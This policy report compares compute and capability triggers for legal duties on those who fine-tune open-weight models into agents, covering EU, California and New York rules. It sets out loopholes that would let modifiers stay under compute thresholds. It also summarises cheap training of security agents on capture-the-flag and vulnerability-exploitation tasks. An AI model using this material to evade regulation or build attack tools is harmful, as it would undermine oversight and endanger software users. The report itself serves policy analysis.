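# Capability-Based and Compute-Based Triggers for Duties on Agentic Fine-Tuners

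## Who modifies open models and what a legal trigger does

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI spend heavily to produce them and then publish the files, so other people can continue the training for their own purposes. Some of these people turn a general language model into an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. AI safety laws place most of their duties on the original developer, the organisation that first trained the model. Whether the laws also cover a modifier, someone else who later changes the model, depends on a trigger, which is the condition that makes a legal duty apply.

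This report compares two kinds of legal trigger. A compute trigger is an amount of computation used in training or modification. A capability trigger is a level of ability that the modifier has measured in the model or has good reason to believe the model has.

### Training and how to count it

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes a huge number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The model's training compute is the total number of these operations.

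Two ways of estimating that sum appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act. The first works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and four on the way back. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other method works from the hardware:

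C = N × L × H × U

That is the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reached.

Fine-tuning is further training after this first large run, usually on far less data. Agentic fine-tuning trains a model for multi-step work with tools. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) explains its vocabulary. A scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the record of everything the model did and saw during it. In supervised fine-tuning, a stronger "teacher" model produces trajectories and the smaller model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the moves in successful attempts more likely. Imitation is simpler, but the smaller model seldom becomes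 much better than its teacher. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, though it stalls if the starting model almost never succeeds.

### A small team and a downloaded model

In July 2025, a research group called Agentica and the cloud company Together AI used reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters, to do software engineering. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) lists eight main contributors and describes the full training recipe. The team collected 4,500 real programming tasks and put each one, with its codebase, in an isolated container. The model had tools to run commands, search, edit files and declare itself finished. The project's own tests then ran on the changed code, and the attempt earned a reward of 1 if the selected tests passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise. Each training step used 64 tasks,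 with eight attempts at each.

After 200 such steps, which took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%. The benchmark consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects, and an agent solves one by writing a change that makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. The hardware formula gives about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP for the run, using the chip speed and 50% utilisation from the European Commission's example for H100s. The true figure is probably lower, since chips in this sort of training often sit idle while test suites run.

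Other teams have had similar results. Shen and two colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used 32 chips and supervised fine-tuning to make a 32-billion-parameter coding agent for about $2,000. It solved 49.5% of the same benchmark, or 54.2% with a longer working memory. In February 2026, a team from Renmin University of China and the recruitment firm BOSS Zhipin reached 61.4% with an older Qwen model (*SWE-Master*, 2026).

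Models can be trained for security work by much the same method, using different exercises. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes 658 training tasks built from public capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to read a hidden string. Open-weight models trained on only 486 good trajectories beat strong baselines by up to 9.9% on three benchmarks of this type. These puzzles are tidier than real intrusions, so the result is better evidence that the training is easy to set up than that the models could carry out real attacks.

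### The chain from developer to user

Agentica published *DeepSWE-Preview* on Hugging Face, the leading model hub, a platform that stores model files and lets anyone download them. The model's page lists Qwen3-32B as its base. The chain therefore runs from Alibaba, the original developer, through the hub to Agentica, the modifier, and through the hub again to whoever downloads the agent. DeepSWE-Preview is an open derivative, a modified model whose own weights are public, so others can modify it in turn.

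Many modifiers start from a model that someone else has already modified. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces "family trees" of models on Hugging Face through many generations of derivatives, and according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice. A third-generation modifier builds on abilities that other developers added, so any rule that compares a modified model with "the original" has to specify which earlier model counts as the original.

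Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, is at the other end of the range. In March 2026 it confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. Cursor had not mentioned Kimi at the launch and confirmed its use only after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, which means that Cursor used roughly three times as much compute on the modification as Moonshot had used on the base. Cursor accessed the model and ran its reinforcement learning on the platform of the hosting firm Fireworks AI, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison (2026). For the successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor again trained Kimi's weights on a large body of code and then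 applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own product, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Customers use that model inside Cursor's editor and do not download it.

The people who modify models range from lone enthusiasts to academic groups, start-ups and multinationals, and some of them mean harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) give the fullest account of them in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They use "downstream developer" broadly, to include people who only write a new scaffold or fine-tune a closed model through its owner's servers. Modifiers can raise risk, even unintentionally, by making a model more capable or by removing its safeguards. They also acknowledged in March 2025 that verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models were surprisingly scarce, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of proving that a modification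 caused the harm.

### Trigger, duty and duty-bearer

A legislature can change what triggers a duty, what the duty requires, or who must carry it out without changing the other two. Arguments about modifiers regularly conflate the three. For example, the objection that a hobbyist cannot pay for expert testing is about what the duty requires, and a lighter duty would answer it as well as a higher trigger would. The trigger itself is at issue when someone objects that a few thousand dollars of training can produce a dangerous agent that no rule covers.

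The EU's arrangement has a trigger, a duty and a bearer of that duty. The trigger for modifiers is a compute threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. For an ordinary model, the duty covers only the modification and includes documenting the change and summarizing the new training data. The modifier bears the duty and becomes a "provider", the AI Act's term for the party that places a model on the market. A hub does not become the provider merely because someone uploads a model to it.

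The law could also place duties on the original developer. It might require the developer to test how far others could extend the model's capabilities, to leave a safety margin for their changes, or to forbid certain modifications in its licence. Williams and colleagues favour starting with such duties and voluntary guidance, then adding direct duties for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. But they concede that many upstream measures are impractical for open models. Once someone has copied a model file, Moonshot cannot withdraw it the way it can cut off a customer on a hosted service.

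They list six types of duty for modifiers themselves. The testing duty refers to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

| Duty | What a modifier might have to do |
|---|---|
| Registration | Tell an authority about plans to modify a model above a certain size |
| Documentation | Update the original developer's technical description to cover the changes |
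| Testing | Evaluate the modified model and produce a safety case for it |
| Safeguards | Add protections, such as safety training, where the modification altered the old ones |
| Incident reporting | Monitor the model and report safety incidents to the original developer, an authority or both |
| Internal policies | Keep a written policy, for example on compliance with copyright law |

The duties vary greatly in how hard they are to meet. Registration and documentation require facts the modifier already has, and a regulator would also learn from a register who the modifiers are before deciding on heavier duties. Testing and safeguards require skills that a good programmer may lack. Aviation law handles a similar range by grading the change. A firm that makes a major change to a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate covering the effect on the whole aircraft, while minor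 changes get lighter treatment.

### Four tests of a good trigger

Williams and her co-authors want a trigger to meet four criteria, each of which is easy to satisfy alone: it should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not apply to too many people.

Company size is easy to measure but would be a poor trigger, because it doesn't reliably indicate what a modified model can do. Three researchers at the Allen Institute built a capable agent, while a large firm may only be adjusting a chatbot's tone.

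A modifier must be able to tell whether the rule applies, and an authority must be able to check. Compute is fairly easy to measure, and the European Commission chose it for that reason, while calling it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Williams and colleagues rate compute "relatively easy to measure", but they acknowledge in the same article that modifiers may not always know their own usage accurately. Capability is harder to measure because a score depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. DeepSWE solved 42% of the benchmark's tasks at a single attempt and 59% when it made 16 attempts and other software picked the best, with no change to the agent's weights.

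A modifier can game a compute threshold by stopping just short of it or by restructuring the training to use less compute. The obvious way to game a capability threshold is to put little effort into testing the model.

A rule that applied to every fine-tuned model would be simple and nearly impossible to evade, but it would also cover thousands of harmless projects that no authority could supervise. Williams and colleagues worry in particular that small firms may leave the market or ignore the law.

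A trigger that does well on one test may do badly on another. The researchers think capability gain is likely to be a good proxy for some risks, but someone has to evaluate the modified model to find it. A general standard, such as having reason to believe that a modification creates unacceptable risk, stays close to the law's purpose and needs less updating as techniques change, but it leaves people unsure whether it covers them. The researchers' tentative proposal therefore mixes general and specific criteria.

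### What a modifier can know, and when

A modifier can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts. The European Commission relies on this for the largest models. Their developers should estimate the total before the main training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the legal threshold. But Williams and colleagues point out that no one can assess capability gain until the modification exists.

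The choice of trigger limits which duties a law can impose. A duty to register a plan or vet the training data in advance needs a trigger that the modifier can evaluate before training, such as compute. A capability trigger can support a duty to test or add safeguards, but for an open derivative that duty has to take effect after training and before the upload, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A testing duty with a capability trigger is also partly circular, because the modifier has to do some testing to learn whether the law requires testing, unless the law allows a reasonable belief in place of a measurement.

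In practice, the distinction between what a modifier knows before training and what it learns afterward is less sharp. Reinforcement learning is difficult to budget for. The DeepSWE team tried it on four other versions of the model, saw no improvement after 100 iterations and abandoned them. The team also tracked the benchmark score as it rose during training, so it could see capability improve before the end. Such tracking gives a modifier early warning that a model is getting better at software engineering, but it doesn't directly measure what the model could do in a cyberattack.

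## Triggers based on compute and company size in current law

The EU's AI Act does not specify when someone who changes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties. It says only, in a recital, that modification or fine-tuning can produce new models. The European Commission addressed this in section 3.2 of its 2025 guidelines, which set the one-third threshold. California and New York have since passed laws that combine a compute figure with a company revenue test, but neither state set a separate threshold for modifiers.

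### The EU's legal test and its compute proxy

The European Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The idea has a precedent in EU product law, where a product may count as new if someone overhauls it to change its performance, purpose or type.

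On its own, this is largely a capability trigger. Compute is only an "indicative criterion". The modifier is likely to be a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modification that used little compute could therefore still make someone a provider if it changed the model enough.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they call for case-by-case assessment, but this may not matter much in practice. In a shorter FAQ for the public, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third of the original compute. A small team that reads this will probably conclude that it only needs to check its compute against that threshold.

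Two other conditions apply before that threshold does. One is who does the training. The European Commission treats all later training by the original developer, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Alibaba could use any amount of compute to turn Qwen3-32B into a coding agent without legally creating a new model, and its existing duties would extend to the result. If Agentica did the same training, it would count as a modification by an outsider, which normally creates no provider duties for anyone below the threshold.

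The modified model also has to be placed on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. The guidelines' examples include uploading a model to a public hub and using it internally to provide a service to others. Someone who trains an attack agent and keeps it on a private machine has not placed it on the market, so they are not a provider, however much compute they used.

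### The arithmetic of one third

The European Commission made the threshold relative because it wanted to treat models equally regardless of their size. By the 6 × P × D formula, training on the same extra data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modifiers of large models for changes that modifiers of small models could make without reaching it.

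If the modifier trains all the parameters of the original model, the six and the P appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out:

6 × P × D(modification) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original)

D(modification) > ⅓ × D(original)

The modifier passes the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The threshold therefore depends on how much data the original developer used, not on the model's size. Two anonymous models in the annex to the guidelines, Model D and Model E, are almost the same size, with 1.5 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, but Model D was trained on 18 trillion tokens and Model E on 36 trillion. If someone trained both on the same additional 8 trillion tokens, the modification of Model D would exceed its limit of 6 trillion, while the modification of Model E would be well under its limit of 12 trillion.

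Original developers have been training small models on more and more data. This raises the threshold for everyone who later modifies those models, even if their modifications are no less risky than before.

A modifier may not know the original figure. If it can neither be expected to know the figure nor estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of one of the Act's fixed thresholds:

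| Original model | Fixed threshold | Substitute limit for the modifier | Time on 64 H100 chips at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3.3 years |
| Any other general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 12 days |

The times in the last column use the same chip speed as the estimate for DeepSWE. By that estimate, DeepSWE's training run would have used at most about half of the lower limit.

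The substitute limits are usually stricter than limits based on the real figure. For example, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a third of that is 2.3 × 10²⁴. A modifier who couldn't find or estimate the original total would face a limit about 70 times lower, so modifiers have a reason to look for it. With an open-weight model, they can count the parameters in the downloaded file, but the number of training tokens is harder to get if the original developer has not announced it. Developers of free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level do not have to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them, even though these modifiers are the most likely to need it.

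In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) also doubt that modifiers can estimate the threshold reliably without the original developer's help. They are compliance professionals who advise or run businesses that use AI. Their larger objection is that some changes need little compute but still substantially alter a model's risks. They describe two ways a business can respond. A cautious business documents every modification as though it were a provider. A more pragmatic one assumes that the duties apply only when it passes the threshold or has clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risk, and accepts that it may have to defend that judgement later.

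The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". The Commission expects more modifications to meet it as modifiers use more compute. Composer 2 may already do so, given how much compute Cursor put into it.

### Which computation counts

Agentic fine-tuning makes training compute harder to calculate, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting weights. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two definitions of training compute. For an ordinary model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a systemic-risk model, or to determine whether a model is one, the Commission uses a broader cumulative total, which generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

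The annex does not mention reinforcement-learning rollouts. They seem to count under the broader definition because a rollout is text that a model generates for use in training, and the Commission includes the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the data is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

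Under the narrower definition, it is unclear whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts. A modifier might argue that only the training passes update the weights, while a regulator might reply that without the rollouts there would be nothing to train on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the modifier trains on every rollout, the total is about eight operations per parameter for each token with generation included and six without it. If it keeps only 10 of every 100 equal-length rollouts, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so including generation makes the total more than four times as large.

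Several other costs stay out of even the cumulative total:

- training a separate reward model, which scores the attempts
- testing the model, including attempts by testers to make it misbehave
- failed experiments that only taught the researchers something
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- training the teacher model that a smaller model imitates

Each exclusion has a reason. Counting safety tests, for example, would penalise developers for testing. But the last two exclusions matter a great deal for agents. A modifier who fine-tunes a model on a strong teacher's recorded trajectories gains some of the ability produced by the teacher's training, but that training adds nothing to the modifier's total. If the trajectories are public, the compute used to generate them isn't counted either. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute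 Accounting*, warn more generally that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws that rely on compute or cost.

The modifier rule and the cumulative total also leave a gap when combined. When a developer starts from existing weights, the annex adds the compute used to train those weights to the new model's total. If the original developer used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic-risk models, and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the modification used less than a third of the original compute, so the modifier isn't a provider on the compute criterion, and the original developer isn't responsible for an outsider's training. The gap exists for any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could close it in a particular case by finding a significant change or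 by designating the model as a systemic-risk model.

Successive modifiers can also nearly double a model's total compute, at any scale, without any of them passing the one-third threshold. For example, three teams could each add 30% of the original compute.

### What a modifier over the EU threshold must do

The duties depend mostly on the model the modifier started from. A modifier that started from an ordinary general-purpose model must document its own changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

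The European Commission exempts a modifier from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for the model. The modifier must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. A team that passed the threshold while training an ordinary open model to find security flaws, and then released the result on these terms, would have those two duties. As a model provider, it would not have to test whether the agent could carry out attacks, unless the result were itself a systemic-risk model.

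When a modifier of a systemic-risk model passes the threshold, the European Commission presumes that the modified model also presents systemic risk. The modifier must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these safety duties. The Commission justifies the duties in its guidelines by arguing that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes well enough, which is a strong assumption about agents that outsiders train with tools and tasks of their own choosing.

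Developers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Endal and colleagues point out that it is unclear what this means for someone who modifies one of these models before then, when the original developer may not yet have produced any documentation.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these rules in place. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none between them, so the articles that classify general-purpose models and set out their providers' duties are unchanged. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, mostly about high-risk systems and prohibited uses, and none alters the modifier rule.

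With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office now has sole authority over an AI system when the same provider developed both the system and its general-purpose model. This change may still affect companies like Cursor, because a company that became the provider of a modified model and sold a product built on it would probably answer to the AI Office for both. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the model rules, so there has been little time for a disputed modification to test the one-third figure.

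### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed people who modify models more directly than any US law since. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

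For a base model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ is 30% of the original compute, which is close to the EU's third. But the California figure was fixed, so it would have stayed the same for a base model trained with ten times the compute, while the EU's limit would be ten times higher. The dollar condition, by contrast, could have loosened the rule over time, because a modifier had to meet both tests and computation tends to get cheaper. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations might eventually have cost less than $10 million and fallen outside the bill.

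Below the fine-tuning threshold, SB 1047 left responsibility with the original developer. The bill called the modified model a "covered model derivative" and required the original developer to take reasonable care against critical harms from derivatives as well as from its own model, so someone was answerable for every modification of a covered model. Critics in the open-source community objected to making the original developer responsible for derivatives, because a company that publishes weights can't control what strangers do with them.

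California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

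Someone who downloads a model that is already over 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars seems to have no duties as a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person has used or intends to use, which suggests that modifiers count only their own compute. The cumulative count does leave room to argue that this person has trained a frontier model, since the finished model embodies more than 10²⁶ operations. The original developer has no explicit duty to answer for the derivative.

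The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's law and replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test. The result for an ordinary modifier is much the same as in California.

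| Rule | When a modifier takes on duties of its own | Someone who cheaply fine-tunes a model already over the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original compute | Normally no provider duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million, on a covered model | No developer duties; the original developer remains responsible |
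| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, probably counting only the modifier's own; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Probably no duties |
| RAISE Act as amended | Similar compute line, with a $500 million revenue test | Probably no duties |

A bill introduced in Congress uses the same threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a federal testing programme before release. The threshold is aimed at the largest original developers, and few modifiers could reach it with their own compute.

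### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest argument for compute-based triggers. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure against records of chips and cloud services. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold leaves out academics and small firms without the law having to define them.

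They propose compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and do not claim that it measures risk well. Authorities should then look at a model's actual capabilities before deciding what precautions to require. On this view, the serious mistake is to miss a dangerous model, which would then go untested. Catching some harmless models matters less because testing can clear them.

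Such misses are most likely with modifiers. The link between compute and capability is strongest when a developer trains a model from scratch. A modifier starts with abilities that came from someone else's training, so its own compute reflects only what it added and is a poor guide to what the finished agent can do. Outside checks are also weaker at this scale. A cloud company would notice an order for tens of thousands of chips, but an order for 64 chips for a week is unremarkable.

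*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that, even for original developers, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, as better data and training methods let smaller models outperform larger ones. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

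Legislators could lower the threshold, but that would give up the advantage that Heim and Koessler value most for small actors. A threshold low enough to cover a week's work on 64 chips would also cover many harmless projects. The EU's test of significant change partly solves this problem because it lets the Commission consider more than the compute figure, but only for modifications it learns about.

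### Regulating large companies instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose basing the trigger on the company instead of the model. Duties would apply to firms that spend very large sums on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works rather than from any one model. For example, a laboratory can be careless with its security, or use a powerful system internally long before releasing it. Under a model-based rule, regulators also have to decide repeatedly whether a new version is a new model, which gets harder as developers gain more of their improvements after the initial training run. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as institutions, without waiting for a particular transaction to cross a threshold.

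Under a spending test, a company over the limit would owe the same duties whether it trained its own model or modified one from Moonshot, and nobody would have to reconstruct how many tokens Moonshot had used. SB 53 instead applies its revenue test on top of a compute test, so a large company that modifies someone else's model with 10²⁵ operations of its own is probably not covered. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell may have the compute, but it escapes the heavier duties because it lacks the revenue.

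Company-based triggers do little to regulate small modifiers. A team like the one at the Allen Institute would never come near a spending or revenue threshold, and a person who intends to build an attack tool has no reason to set up a large company. A company-based law could still require the large companies that make base models to consider what others could make of their weights before publishing them, and SB 1047 tried something similar. But many of the most popular open-weight models come from Chinese developers, whom an American state may struggle to supervise, and the duty would end at publication, when the modifier's work begins.

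## How much capability agentic fine-tuning adds for little compute

Critics of compute triggers rely on the claim that a modifier can give an open model dangerous new abilities with far less compute than any legal threshold. Published results strongly indicate that agentic fine-tuning takes little compute and raises benchmark scores, but they are less clear about whether the added ability is dangerous. When OpenAI trained one of its own open models to be as good as possible at cyberattacks, the model barely improved.

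### DeepSWE against the EU threshold

DeepSWE, the coding agent that Agentica and Together AI trained in six days, is a good test case because both the run and its base model, Qwen3-32B, are well documented. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports about 36 trillion tokens of training data. Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters on every token, so the earlier estimate of about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model of this size applies. That gives an EU limit of about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true limit is slightly higher because Alibaba then trained the model to reason, and that training counts towards the total.

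An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is running at about 40% of its peak. At that rate, six days on 64 chips comes to:

64 × 518,400 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1/170 of the limit, or about 1/140 under the earlier assumption of 50% utilisation. Either way, the run used roughly 0.2% of the compute used to train the base model. Agentica could have repeated it back to back for more than two years without exceeding the limit.

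This count leaves out the four variants that the team abandoned after 100 training steps each. If each of those steps used as much compute as a step in the 200-step final run, including them would roughly triple the total to 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than one-fiftieth of the limit.

If Alibaba had kept its token count secret, the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would have applied, which is only about 2.5 times the compute Agentica used. A longer run could then have made Agentica a provider, even with the same base model and much the same resulting agent.

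### Other published runs

Later teams have achieved results similar to DeepSWE's at lower cost. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) reports that training on 16 H100s raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 39.4%, at less than half the cost of earlier models with similar scores. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a ten-point rise, to 42%, for a smaller Qwen3 model on a version of the benchmark that covers several programming languages.

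Runs aimed at security skills can be smaller still. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,464 trajectories of simulated capture-the-flag play. No trajectory was longer than 32,768 tokens and the model went through the set twice, so it trained on at most 620 million tokens. That took no more than 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 19,000 times below the EU limit. The DeepSWE cluster could have done it in under an hour and a half. The same researchers used only 486 trajectories for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, which would take about four minutes on that cluster. These figures exclude the compute used by the larger models that produced the trajectories, but including it would still leave the totals far below the limit.

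The largest gain comes from a newer and much bigger model. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion per token. They tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. The agent receives a description of a known flaw and the program's source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. With an hour per task, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. It overtook two larger open models tested under the same conditions, Kimi K2.7 (51.7%) and GLM 5.2 (43.3%). GLM 5.2 had been its teacher, so a model trained by imitation can outperform its teacher, at least when it learns only from the teacher's successes.

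| Source | Base model | Training compute | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 64 H100s for six days, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42% |
| *SkyRL-Agent* | Qwen3-32B | 16 H100s | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4% | 39.4% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | At most 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Three capture-the-flag benchmarks | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* | Qwen3-32B | At most 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | The same three benchmarks | 22.0% | 31.9% |
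| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | 256 GPUs, no run time given | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |

All scores are for a single attempt at each task. Without a run time, nobody can work out the exact compute for the last row, but it was probably well under the EU limit too. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on as many tokens as Qwen3, the limit of a third of the original compute would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed assumed for DeepSWE, 256 chips would need more than four months to reach that, which would be a very long time for three passes over a fine-tuning dataset.

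### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise of 20 percentage points means different things on different tests, so raw scores don't show how much ordinary training a fine-tuning run replaces. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then enhances it, for example by fine-tuning it to use a web browser. C′ is the compute the developer would have needed to reach the improved test score through ordinary training alone. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

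The researchers worked from published results for techniques such as tool use, prompting, scaffolds and better fine-tuning data, and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. For example, Meta researchers made Toolformer by fine-tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the smaller model's original training.

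Gains of this size undermine fixed thresholds as well as relative ones. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic-risk models, but an enhancement with a gain of 5 would make it perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the relevant task.

Zhuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of several sizes as security agents, which allows a rough estimate of the gain. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 23.2% after fine-tuning, slightly more than the 22.0% the 32-billion-parameter model averaged without it. Alibaba trained both on the same 36 trillion tokens, so the larger model took four times as much compute. On these tests, fine-tuning therefore improved performance as much as multiplying the training compute by about 4 or more, while using less than 0.002% of the smaller model's original compute. The estimate is crude, partly because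 Alibaba also used its larger models to help train its smaller ones.

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, and they warned that an enhancement often helps in one domain while more pre-training tends to help everywhere. In one of their examples, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many other language tests.

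### Improvements that need no training

Some of the cheapest improvements don't change the weights. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked what an attacker could do with eight hours on one H100, which cost less than $36. They started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that solved 58% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges for high-school students. Within that budget, they raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

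Most of this improvement came from using more compute while the agent was working. The researchers let it make repeated attempts, take more steps or rewrite its own instructions after a failure, and rewriting the instructions helped most. They also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, which improved its results on new challenges. But training took a relatively large amount of compute for such a small compute budget, and longer training made the model's later attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

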